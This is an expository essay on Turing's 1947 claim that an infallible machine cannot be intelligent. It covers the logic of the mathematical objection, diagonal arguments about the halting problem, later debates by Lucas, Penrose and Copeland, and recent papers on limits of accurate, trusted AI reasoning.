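# Turing's claim that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent

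## What Turing said in 1947, and the objection he was answering

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was the British mathematician who worked out in 1936 what a computing machine can and cannot do in principle. After the Second World War he set about designing a real one, and on 20 February 1947 he described the design to the London Mathematical Society. Near the end of the talk he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that several mathematical theorems come very close to stating this. He made the remark as one step in defending the idea of machine intelligence against an objection from mathematical logic. People now quote it on its own, as if it were a general law that anyone who wants a reliable machine must give up some of its intelligence.

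The talk began at 5 p.m. at Burlington House in London. Its subject was the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, which Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research institute. Most of the talk was about engineering, and about a quarter dealt with memory alone, which was to consist of some 200 tubes of mercury with pulses of sound travelling through them. The machine had not yet been built; a small pilot version ran its first program in May 1950. The philosopher Jack Copeland reprints the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004) and calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. It was first published in 1986, according to Turing's biographer, Hodges, in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*.

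### The logic behind the objection

A formal system consists of a fixed set of starting formulas, called axioms, and fixed rules for getting new formulas from old ones. A formula is provable if some finite chain of applications of the rules leads to it from the axioms. Checking a finished chain takes no insight, so a machine can do it, but finding one may require insight.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A system is consistent if no statement is provable in it along with its own negation. Gödel's incompleteness theorem left open the mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether there is a definite method for determining whether any given formula is provable.

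Turing settled that question in a 1936 paper. He first defined a "definite method" as whatever can be done by a certain simple kind of machine, one that follows a finite table of instructions while reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Logicians call it a Turing machine, and any computer program amounts to one. He then proved that no Turing machine can correctly tell, for every formula, whether it is provable. Hilbert's question is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer yes or no correctly in every case. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing's own proof used a closely related problem, whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0.

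Turing carefully distinguished this result from Gödel's. If Gödel had shown instead that, for every formula, either it or its negation was provable, a machine could list all the provable formulas and would eventually reach one or the other. Incompleteness removes that guarantee, but it does not by itself rule out a cleverer method of deciding whether a formula is provable. Turing's proof shows that no such method exists.

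Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013) repeats an illustration that Gödel used in a 1939 lecture. Someone types a formula into a machine and turns a crank, and a bell rings if the formula is provable. Otherwise the machine stays silent. Turing showed that no machine can always settle the question this way. A machine can eventually ring for every provable formula and never ring for an unprovable one, but a person waiting beside it cannot tell whether a silent machine will ring later. Such a machine is never wrong, in the sense that every answer it gives is correct, but it runs forever on unprovable formulas without answering. The theorem rules out a machine for sorting formulas that always answers and is never wrong.

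### The passage, step by step

Turing raises the objection after a page about learning. In reply to the complaint that computers only carry out their instructions, he imagines a machine that rewrites its own instructions until they have changed beyond recognition. He compares it to a pupil who has learned a lot from a teacher but has gone well beyond the lessons. He then says one might argue that machine intelligence is a contradiction in terms. The mild form of this objection is just the everyday idea that acting like a machine means being inflexible, which he attributes to the tiny memories of past machines.

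The "more aggressive form" of the objection comes from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must in some cases fail to give an answer. A mathematician given the same formula would look for new methods of proof, and so "ought eventually to be able to reach a decision about any given formula". So the mathematician seems to have an ability that no machine has. Turing later called this the mathematical objection. The logician Emil Post had a version of it by 1921, and the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have since made it famous.

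The second step does not follow from the theorem alone, which shows only that the machine must sometimes fail to answer or sometimes answer wrongly. The objector concludes that it must sometimes be silent because he assumes that wrong answers are ruled out. Turing challenges that assumption. He argues that the machine deserves "fair play", and that instead of letting it fall silent, "we could arrange that it gives occasional wrong answers". Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques. We overlook their blunders and give them another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy".

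Turing's famous sentence comes after this argument and opens with "In other words then". It restates what he has just argued, which helps to settle the meaning of its two ambiguous terms. "Infallible" could mean never wrong, or it could mean never wrong and always giving an answer. On the second meaning the sentence is true but uninformative, since no machine for this task can be infallible, whether or not it is intelligent. The first meaning makes the sentence informative. A machine that must never be wrong will have to leave some formulas undecided, which the objector counts as falling short of the mathematician. "Intelligent" then has the objector's sense of being able to reach a decision about any formula. Read this way, Turing's claim that several theorems "say almost exactly that" is fair. The "almost" is needed because none of them contains the word "intelligent".

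The usual quotation leaves out the next sentence, where Turing says that the theorems "say nothing about how much intelligence may be displayed" by a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility". The objector argued that the theorems limit the intelligence of all machines. Turing concludes that the limit applies only to machines that must never make mistakes, a requirement nobody places on mathematicians. He then extends his plea for fair treatment of machines. Mathematicians get a long training, so the machine should have one too, and it should have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards. He suggests starting with chess.

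The sentence reads quite differently when quoted alone. Turing thinks people are unfair to expect infallibility from a machine, but out of context the expectation looks like a reasonable specification that machines cannot meet. The option of abstaining is also lost, so error seems the only alternative to infallibility, although the objector's machine never erred and sometimes gave no answer. The worst distortion turns a claim about one absolute demand on one kind of task into a trade-off, absent from the passage, in which each gain in reliability reduces intelligence. Turing also did not say that mistakes make a machine intelligent, only that the theorems set no limit once we permit mistakes.

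### Earlier and later versions

Turing had connected intelligence with mistakes before the 1947 lecture. In his technical report on the ACE, drafted in late 1945, he remarked that a machine could easily play bad chess, and that there were signs it could "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He mentioned no theorem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Hodges calls the reference to mistakes puzzling and finds the explanation in the 1947 talk. Copeland suspects that Turing had in mind heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb that usually work and which he knew well from wartime codebreaking machines. The chess example supports Copeland's reading, because chess is finite and the obstacle to perfect play is the number of positions, not undecidability. It looks as though Turing had two reasons for tolerating error, one practical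 and one logical, and the later texts mix them.

Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, lists five reasons people have for thinking intelligent machines impossible. The fourth is the mathematical objection, and this time he states its hidden assumption. If one uses machines to determine which theorems are true and "is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result", then any given machine will sometimes give no answer. Turing replies that the argument depends on the machine making no mistakes, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence".

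He illustrates the point with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a small boy. Asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, Gauss immediately wrote down 483, presumably because he saw that the numbers were evenly spaced and used the short formula for such sums. Turing then imagines a class given six sums, the first five with evenly spaced terms. In the sixth, 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 199, the ninth term is 112 instead of the 111 that the pattern requires. Gauss might miss this, use the formula and get a total that is one too low. The duller children, who add the terms one by one, would be unlikely to make that mistake. The story shows how the same habit can lead a clever person to both right and wrong answers. It has no bearing on the theorems, though, because a machine can add up a finite list without ever giving a wrong answer or failing to answer.

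*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) named this the "Mathematical Objection" and recast the theorem as a question put to a machine under interrogation. The machine is told about a second machine, related to it in a certain simple way, and asked whether that second machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The reply will be "either wrong or not forthcoming", so this version covers both kinds of failure. Turing's short answer is that nobody has proved the human intellect free of such limits. He grants that we feel superior when we catch a machine out, but says that we get too many things wrong ourselves to be very pleased about it. He adds that each triumph is over only one machine, and there may be "other machines cleverer again".

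The 1950 paper also draws a distinction that the 1947 talk lacks, between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement from a machine that is working correctly, such as one that generalises from past cases. Turing's argument for fallible machines covers only errors of conclusion. Near the end of the paper, in the text that Copeland reprints, he connects error with learning. He writes that learnt processes do not give complete certainty of result, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt".

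About 1951 Turing returned to the subject in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. He grants that a theorem-testing machine can be relied on unless it breaks down, while a mathematician makes a certain proportion of mistakes. But he believes the danger of mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's "power of sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method". This goes further than his 1947 position, which treated error as something to forgive, and it is the nearest he comes to the law that people read into the famous sentence. He offers it as a belief, though, and cites no theorem. His evidence is that the most reliable people seldom hit upon really new methods.

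Turing also did not think that making errors was enough for intelligence. In the same talk, he points out that a machine that made every possible statement would eventually make every true one, but its verdicts would be "quite worthless". The machine has to make true statements more often than false ones. A machine that kept making the same sort of mistake, and that nobody could argue out of it, would also reveal its lack of intelligence.

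### Whether error, learning or fairness carries the reply

Commentators disagree about which part of Turing's reply answers the objection. Hodges, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, emphasizes the admission of error. He argues that mathematicians make mistakes, so they do not see the truth infallibly, which makes Gödel's theorem irrelevant and means the computer need not do worse than they do. Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, emphasizes learning. In his account, Turing accepted that no finite set of rules generates every mathematical truth, but saw no upper limit to the truths that people can prove, because people invent new rules. Turing's solution was to program a computer that also discovers new rules.

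Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, takes a similar view and develops it into what he calls a multi-machine picture of mind. In this picture, a learner is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of development, but changing the learner's instructions makes it equivalent to a different one. A theorem about what any single machine cannot do then seems not to limit the succession of machines as a whole. Copeland finds an early form of this idea in a letter of about 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman, in which Turing imagines "different machines allowing different sets of proofs".

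This fits the talk of about 1951, where Turing passes directly from the objection to the education of machines. It fits the 1947 lecture less well. Copeland quotes the lines about new methods of proof as a sign of Turing's own emphasis on learning, but in the lecture they belong to the objector, and Turing's reply begins only after them. Copeland himself also raises a logical difficulty, drawing on a remark of Gödel's. If a mechanical plan governs the whole succession of machines, then one machine can carry out the plan, and the theorem applies to that machine. Copeland guesses that Turing would have pointed to the random element he wanted in learning machines. Random choices would make the succession unpredictable, but would not necessarily make its answers right. So learning alone probably does not get a machine past the theorem, and Turing's answer to the objection still depends on allowing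 the machine to make mistakes. Learning adds a reason to tolerate those mistakes, since a machine that learns can correct them.

Hodges and Copeland disagree about how Turing's views developed. Hodges holds that in 1938 Turing left room for moments of intuition that no machine could reproduce, and that he dropped the idea around 1941, impressed by what mechanical methods had achieved at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre. Copeland answers that there is "no textual evidence whatever" for such a change and treats the later work as a development of the earlier. Turing's 1947 reply holds on either account, because it requires only that mathematicians make mistakes.

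Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, starts instead from the words "fair play". Value alignment is the project of designing AI that conforms to human values, and Estrada counts Turing's plea as an early contribution to it, in which Turing, unusually, asks people to change their behaviour. Estrada takes Turing to be objecting to a double standard, in which people judge a machine's work more harshly than a human's work at the same task. Estrada proposes a "Fair Play Turing Test", which a machine passes when it meets the standards by which people judge human performance at that task. Turing's lines about mercy support this reading. However, equal standards do not settle how high the standard should be, and Estrada allows that we might hold driverless cars to stricter safety rules than human drivers without doing anything wrong. Turing's own example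 was a mathematician working on a proof, where a blunder means little more than having to try again.

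## What the theorems prove, and what a machine gains by being allowed to err

Turing's lecture relied on a theorem without proving it. The proof takes a few lines and shows exactly where a machine must fail and how it can fail. The halting problem gives the simplest version of the proof.

### One diagonal argument in full

Let M be any program that reads the text of another program and tries to tell whether that program will ever stop. M may answer "halts" or "does not halt", or it may abstain by printing "I don't know" or by running forever without printing anything. M can be anything from a crude rule of thumb to the most capable AI system anyone ever builds.

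We can write a second program, D, that contains a copy of M. D first runs M on D's own text, which a program can obtain by a standard trick. If M prints "halts" or "I don't know", D enters an endless loop. If M prints "does not halt", D stops. If M never prints anything, D runs forever because it never gets past this first step.

Both definite answers are therefore wrong. M can avoid an error about D only by not answering, but then D runs forever, so the correct answer is "does not halt" and M did not give it. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a machine's own description to construct a question the machine can't answer correctly. Since M could be any program, no machine can answer every case of the halting problem correctly.

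A machine that always answers must err about infinitely many programs. Suppose it erred about only 50. A new program could contain a list of those 50 with the right answers, check the list first, and use the old machine for everything else. It would always answer and never be wrong, which is impossible. Nobody may know which programs belong on the list, but the theorem rules out every possible program, including those that nobody could find. The same argument shows that a machine that is never wrong must abstain on infinitely many programs.

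There would therefore be infinitely many of Turing's "occasional wrong answers". They could still be rare, because the argument from the list doesn't establish a minimum frequency for them. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, yet only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares.

### The premise that the famous sentence needs

A machine can still be built that is never wrong. To determine whether a given program halts, it can start from true axioms of arithmetic, generate every possible chain of formulas, shortest first, and check whether each chain is a valid proof. It answers when it finds a proof that the program halts or a proof that it does not. Every answer is correct because the axioms are true. The machine finds an answer for every program that halts, because a record of the run amounts to a proof, and for many programs that do not halt, but it never answers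 for the rest.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, points out that Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem (that four colours are always enough for a flat map) each amount to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never halts. The four-colour theorem has a proof that a computer can check, so a blind search from suitable axioms would eventually find one, though not in any practical amount of time.

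The theorem therefore shows that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent only if intelligence requires an answer to every question of this kind. That is a very demanding standard. Fermat stated his theorem in 1637, and mathematicians did not accept a proof until 358 years later. Nobody concludes from this that the mathematicians who lacked a proof were unintelligent.

A defender of the premise could say that being able to answer eventually, given unlimited time, is enough. Gödel saw that the case against machines depends on humans having this ability. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human could ever solve. He rejected the second possibility but did not claim that his theorem ruled it out. Copeland calls the premise "rationalistic optimism" and notes that Penrose, whose argument depends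 on it, appears to give it up when he allows that human insight may be unable to settle every halting question. Turing's short answer in 1950 was, in effect, that nobody had proved this premise.

Turing's follow-up sentence is correct that the theorems set no limit to the intelligence of machines that make no pretence at infallibility. But it can mislead in the other direction, because the theorems do limit how often such machines can be right. The construction of D does not depend on M being free of error elsewhere, so even a machine that makes many other mistakes either gets D wrong or fails to answer.

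Charlesworth has turned this into a general result, which he calls the COAT theorem. It covers any "agent", defined as something that maps inputs to outputs, including a person, a committee or an AI system that uses pseudorandom numbers. He proves that either no computer program can reproduce the agent's behaviour, or there is a particular halting question that the agent cannot answer correctly. An agent that replied "true" to everything would get every true statement right, so the agent must instead choose between two opposite statements about the same program, and only its first choice counts. Charlesworth quotes the 1947 passage and infers that Turing was unaware that a theorem of this sort was possible. That seems doubtful, because Turing's 1950 phrase "either wrong or not forthcoming" already covers machines that err, and Charlesworth derives his theorem easily from Turing's.

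### Whether error buys power

If fallible machines face the same limit, whether they gain anything from permission to err depends on what "permission to err" means.

One way to build a fallible machine is to let it toss coins. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, take this to be the natural model of admissible mistakes. They are replying to Turing's 1948 report and do not quote his 1947 sentence. Their main evidence is that coin-tossing machines compute exactly the same functions as ordinary ones, a theorem de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved in 1956.

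Suppose a coin-tossing machine answers every question of some yes-or-no problem correctly with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary machine can work through the possible sequences of tosses, from shortest to longest, and keep one running total of the probability of those that lead to "yes" and another for "no". Only the total for the right answer can pass one half, and it eventually must. The ordinary machine then prints that answer and stops, without tossing a coin or risking a mistake. Since no ordinary machine can solve the halting problem, no coin-tossing machine can solve it in this sense either. As Calude and colleagues say, the only difference is speed, since giving up the guarantee of a correct answer sometimes allows faster computation.

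They go too far in concluding that Turing's reply to the mathematical objection no longer stands. In 1947 Turing asked that machines and mathematicians be judged by the same standard, and a result about coin tossing doesn't affect that request. The 1956 theorem is evidence against a popular version of his famous sentence, in which unreliability is itself a source of ability. Random mistakes don't expand what a machine can compute, although a machine that tolerates them may save time.

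The situation is different if the machine may take back its answers. Putnam and Gold independently studied this kind of machine in 1965. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam considered a machine that may "change its mind" any finite number of times, provided that its last answer is correct. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold described an endless sequence of guesses and counted a problem as solved in the limit if, from some point on, all the guesses are the same and correct. In both cases the user gives up the ability to tell when the machine has finished.

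These machines can handle the halting problem. Given a program P, the machine first prints "does not halt". It then runs P one step at a time, and if P ever stops, it prints "halts". If P stops after a million steps, the machine's answer is wrong until then and right afterwards. If P never stops, the first answer is right. Either way, the machine ends up with the right answer and changes it at most once.

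The diagonal argument does not defeat this machine, because D has to act on an answer that may still change. If D acts on the first answer, "does not halt", it halts, and the machine changes its answer to "halts". To make the machine's final answer wrong, D would have to wait for that answer, but nothing marks "does not halt" as final. A person watching the screen can't tell whether "does not halt" will stay there either, though "halts" is certain once it appears. In Putnam's words, we are "never sure that we have the correct answer".

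Putnam also showed that trial and error settles exactly those questions that an ordinary computer could settle if it could consult a device that correctly answered every halting question. If there is a fixed limit on how many times the machine may change its answer, the method settles fewer questions, though it still settles the halting problem, which needs only one change. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating the limit operation enough times, so that each guess is itself the outcome of an endless sequence of guesses, yields any function definable in arithmetic. Each repetition makes the answers less accessible to a user.

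The ability to revise is useful, but it is easy to overrate. A simpler machine could run P and ring a bell if P stops. It would never be wrong, but it would often be silent. The halting machine does the same work and differs only in displaying "does not halt" until P stops. This adds no certainty, but it gives a provisional answer to someone who has to act before the question is settled. If the user sets a deadline and takes whatever answer is on the screen then, the machine becomes an ordinary one that always answers, and it gives wrong answers for infinitely many programs.

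In 2002, the computer scientist Peter Kugel used these ideas to reinterpret Turing as believing that machines limited to computing could only fake intelligence, and that real intelligence would need enough "initiative" to do more than compute. A machine that revises its answers without ever declaring one final does more than compute, in the sense that it settles questions that no ordinary computation can.

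Turing's own words give this some support. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes the 1948 report, where Turing says that intelligence takes more than discipline and calls the rest "initiative". Sieg also quotes Turing's 1950 remark that intelligent behaviour presumably departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation. But Turing never described a machine whose answers are right in the limit, and the wrong answers he asked people to forgive in 1947 were simply wrong answers. The revising machine is also an ordinary computer running an ordinary program. Only the way people agree to read its output has changed, so it is a weak basis for saying that Turing thought computers could not be intelligent.

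### Lucas, Penrose and the appeal to error

Lucas based his 1961 version of the mathematical objection on Gödel's theorem. Any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which is true but which the machine cannot prove. Lucas argues that a person can see that the sentence is true and therefore is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, which he argues the person can also see is true.

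We can set up the same contest with M and D. An onlooker can work out that D runs forever, which M cannot correctly report, but only by assuming that M is never wrong. Without that assumption, the onlooker does not know what D will do, since M might output "does not halt", and D would then stop. The objection's reliance on this assumption is why the appeal to error is so damaging to it, and why both Lucas and Penrose resist that appeal.

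Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, asks anyone who claims that a certain machine matches the human mind whether that machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent, and because everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, it would affirm anything, whereas people are selective. If it would not, there is something it cannot prove, so it must be consistent, and a person can then see that its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but in his 1961 paper he called these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", because we generally drop them when we notice them (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*).

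The dilemma assumes that a machine with one contradiction in it would draw every conclusion that follows. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, gives an example of why this is unrealistic for people. A colleague said that 91 is a prime number, and then said that it is not. In standard logic it follows that 4 is prime, but it would be pedantic to hold the colleague to that. A machine that answers questions one at a time could be just as harmlessly inconsistent. Lucas also considers a machine whose contradiction would take a very long time to surface, and he concedes that "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing" against this suggestion. He then argues that people who regard reason as inconsistent have undermined their own right to argue. That may be true if they think reason is bound to collapse, but Turing needed only the much milder claim that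 mathematicians sometimes get things wrong.

Penrose distinguishes a mathematician's ordinary mistakes, which the mathematician can correct, from what the mathematician regards as "unassailable truth". Penrose's argument requires only the second group to be free of error, but it is hard to say what belongs in it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that the idea was too vague, and pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. Kempe published the proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood exposed its flaw only in 1890.

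Even if mathematicians had a core of unassailable truths, this would not rule out that the mind is a machine, because a machine that is never wrong could produce exactly those truths without producing its own Gödel sentence. Penrose therefore needs mathematicians to *know* that their core is free of error, and the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a machine. Penrose's argument also seems to prove too much. He admits that it works equally well against an imaginary computer with a device that answers every halting question. Copeland shows that the argument can be repeated against ever stronger devices of this kind, so it rules out each new candidate for the mind.

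In his 2016 article, Charlesworth quotes the 1947 passage, along with ten later critics, against the assumption that human reasoners are infallible. One of these critics, the logician Martin Davis, notes that Frege, Church, Quine and other great logicians proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Charlesworth presumes that Turing had in mind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The lecture suggests otherwise, since Turing was talking about sorting provable formulas from unprovable ones. Charlesworth's main point still holds, because a single contradiction among infinitely many statements is enough to make Gödel's theorem inapplicable.

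### A succession of fallible machines

Copeland's picture of the mind as a succession of different Turing machines offers another way to resist the objection, one that does not start from error. Turing hinted at this picture in 1936, when he discussed a sequence of digits that no machine can compute. He left open the possibility that people could work out as many digits as they liked, provided they found "an essentially new method" whenever the old ones stopped working.

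Gödel's rejoinder was that a mechanical plan for the succession would itself amount to one machine. Suppose a program generates the machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, each never wrong and each answering more questions than the last. A single program can run them all in parallel and output every answer that any of them gives. That program is never wrong either, so the diagonal argument applies to it, and there are questions that no machine in the succession ever answers.

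Gödel hoped that the plan was not mechanical. In a note of 1972 he wrote that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", citing how mathematicians find stronger and stronger axioms for set theory. He admitted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) recounts two sceptical responses. The logician Hao Wang observed that the stages of the mind's development might be related in a computable way, in which case one self-modifying "supercomputer" could match them all. Stephen Kleene, a founder of computability theory, dismissed Gödel's hope as "pie in the sky", because one must be able to state a method's instructions in advance. Sieg finds that Turing also treated the step from one machine to the next as non-mechanical, but expected it to come from learning and experiment, whereas Gödel expected it to come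 from a deeper grasp of mathematical concepts.

Gödel's reply is correct, but it has a different effect if the machines in the succession are allowed to be wrong. Let M1 run a given program for one step, M2 for two steps, M3 for three, and so on, and let each machine answer "halts" if the program has stopped by then and "does not halt" otherwise. Each machine always answers, and each is wrong about infinitely many programs. The succession is mechanical, so one machine can carry it out, as Gödel said. This is the revising machine of Putnam and Gold. Because later machines correct earlier ones, its answer to every halting question is eventually right and stays right, though at every stage some of its answers are still wrong. No mechanical succession of machines that are never wrong, each keeping the answers of the last, can eventually get every question right, because some questions would go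 unanswered at every stage.

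## Whether reliable AI must fall short of general intelligence

A machine that is never wrong has to leave some questions unanswered. Two recent papers argue from limits of this kind that reliable AI cannot match human intelligence, or that human-like AI cannot be fully reliable. Both conclusions resemble Turing's 1947 sentence, but neither paper quotes it. The papers cite other works by Turing and rely on their own theorems.

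### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. By "safe" they meant only that the system never makes a false claim. In the FORC 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), they replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The core proof stayed the same, but the new terms are less likely to mislead, since a system that makes no false claims could still do great harm.

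In their definitions, an AI system either solves a problem or abstains. It is accurate if it is never wrong. A group of people trusts it if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate, for whatever reason. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof is a diagonal argument about programs that stop on every input, which Panigrahy and Sharan call "well-behaved". Let A be an accurate AI system that labels each program "well-behaved" or "not well-behaved", or answers "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and uses no randomness. Like D in the halting argument, Gödel_program runs A on its own text, then loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops otherwise. Either label would be wrong, so an accurate A must answer "don't know". Gödel_program then stops, which makes it well-behaved.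 People who trust A can conclude this by the same reasoning, which solves a problem that A cannot solve, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

The full proof also covers systems that toss coins or sometimes run forever. Gödel_program now takes two inputs, a program P and a step-by-step record T of a run of A. It checks that T is a genuine record of A examining P. If T ends with the verdict "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns "Not" followed by P's output. In most other cases it returns 0. If A is accurate, the verdict guarantees that P stops, so Gödel_program always stops too. If some run of A ended with the verdict that Gödel_program is well-behaved, then Gödel_program, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to output "Not" followed by its own output. No finite text fits that description, so the program would call itself forever and the verdict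 would be false. An accurate A therefore never reaches that verdict, whatever the results of its coin tosses.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and finding routes through a network. One version concerns whether a program stops within T steps, which any machine can settle with enough time. They construct a program for which a short proof gives the answer, but an accurate, trusted system must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps.

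Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the demand for accuracy. Suppose a coin-tossing system says "halts" about some program with probability p. They call the system calibrated if the program's actual probability of halting is always within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They then build a program that asks the system many times whether the program itself will halt. It loops if "halts" seems to come up more than half the time, and stops if it seems to come up less. Any value of p above zero violates calibration. For example, if p is 0.4, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. A calibrated system that always finishes can therefore never say "halts" about this program, which then provably halts with probability at least 0.99. They conclude that the system abstains every time. Their tolerance would also let it say "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, but that answer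 is no better than abstaining.

This definition of calibration is unusual because it applies to each program separately, whereas calibration normally concerns averages. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The theorem doesn't rule out a system that is calibrated on average but badly wrong about one strange program. An ordinary program either halts or doesn't, so the tolerance of 0.25 just allows the system to answer wrongly up to a quarter of the time. The 1956 theorem on coin-tossing machines had already shown that a machine allowed such errors still can't solve the halting problem.

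### An assumption that people can use and the system cannot

People prove only that Gödel_program is well-behaved if A is accurate, and they take A's accuracy on trust. Panigrahy and Sharan allow that trust to rest on testing, in which case the "provably correct" human solution is only as reliable as the tests. If A has a fault that nobody has noticed, the people may be wrong too.

A could truthfully print the same conditional statement about itself, but it cannot state the conclusion without the condition. Suppose engineers give A the premise that it is accurate, and A acts on whatever follows from its premises. A would reason as the people did and answer "well-behaved". Gödel_program would then loop, so adding the premise would have made it false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is closely related.

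People avoid this problem only because Gödel_program does not consult them. It doesn't consult other machines either, so a second AI system, B, could contain the premise that A is accurate and correctly report that A's Gödel_program is well-behaved. The theorem therefore distinguishes A from outsiders, human or machine, that assume A is accurate. It gives no reason to think that people can do something that AI in general cannot.

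Panigrahy and Sharan consider a related objection, that engineers could train an improved system to solve A's Gödel_program. They reply that the improved system has a Gödel_program of its own. This is correct, and Gödel made the same point about a mechanical succession of machines. But it shows only that each system has a program it cannot solve, and an outsider can still solve each of those programs.

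People have blind spots of the same kind. Nobody can write out a committee of mathematicians as a program, but we can imagine a box with a single button marked "this box will stop". If the committee presses the button within a year, the box runs forever; otherwise it stops when the year ends. A committee that is never wrong cannot press the button, but a visitor who trusts the committee can announce that the box will stop. The members can work this out too, but they cannot give it as their verdict, and A is in the same position. By the standard that Panigrahy and Sharan set for AI, this committee would fall short of human-level reasoning. Charlesworth's theorem about agents makes a similar point with halting questions.

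Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is better than every machine's. They grant that people are error-prone and say they only want to show a separation. The separation is real, but it is between a system that is not allowed to make mistakes and people who are. Turing complained about this double standard in 1947.

To the objection that their examples are extreme, they concede that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also concerned worst cases and still marked the limits of mathematics and computation. They add, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might in practice encounter programs that call them. This is plausible, since developers could easily ask an AI model to review software that uses the same model. But ordinary software does not do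 the opposite of what its reviewer predicts, and a reviewer loses very little by answering "don't know" about the rare program that does.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues come closer to Turing's wording, writing that "human-like intelligence in AI necessarily comes with human-like fallibility". They quote his 1936 and 1950 papers.

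Consistent reasoning here means that an AI which answers a question correctly also answers it correctly in every equivalent wording. Someone who can tell that Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, should reach the same answer when John is mentioned first. The main example is a patient who needs a fixed total dose from two treatments that may deliver it at different rates. The patient finishes soonest by using only the faster treatment. If the rates are equal, any split takes the same time.

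The difficulty comes from how the question may describe the rates. It can give each rate as a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to a number. Two such programs might both print 0.5 for a billion steps before one of the rates turns out to be slightly lower. An AI that has to answer must stop reading at some point. The paradox has five parts:

1. Suppose each problem in a suitable collection comes in only one wording. Then some AI never gives a wrong answer and solves them all. The collection contains only one tie, so the AI can store the wording of the tie and, for every other problem, wait until a difference appears.
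2. If an AI accepts every equivalent wording and always answers, it gives infinitely many wrong answers, no matter how much time and memory it has.
3. No program that always answers can detect all of these errors, even with a correct solution to compare. A tie has many correct solutions, so an answer that differs from one of them may still be right. Tossing coins does not help, because no randomised checker can do better than a coin flip on every question.
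4. For at least one question, an AI can give a correct answer that no AI can prove correct from the standard axioms of mathematics.
5. An AI that may say "I don't know" can reason consistently and never be wrong. The user sets a time limit, and the AI returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With a long enough limit it solves every problem except the tie, on which it always abstains.

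Bastounis and colleagues show how to write questions that a given AI will get wrong. Such a question contains the AI's own code. The programs that describe the two rates run a copy of the AI on the question itself, and print one half for both rates while the copy is working. If the copy's answer favours the second treatment, the programs lower the second rate slightly, so that the correct answer is to use only the first. If it gives any other answer, they lower the first rate. The change is small enough to be consistent with everything the programs have already printed. If the copy never answers, the rates stay equal and any split would have been correct, but the AI never gives one.

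This is another diagonal argument, although Bastounis and colleagues stress that the problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. In the programming language MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code. Writing K different questions adds roughly log₁₀(K) characters to each, so writing a trillion adds only about 12 characters per question.

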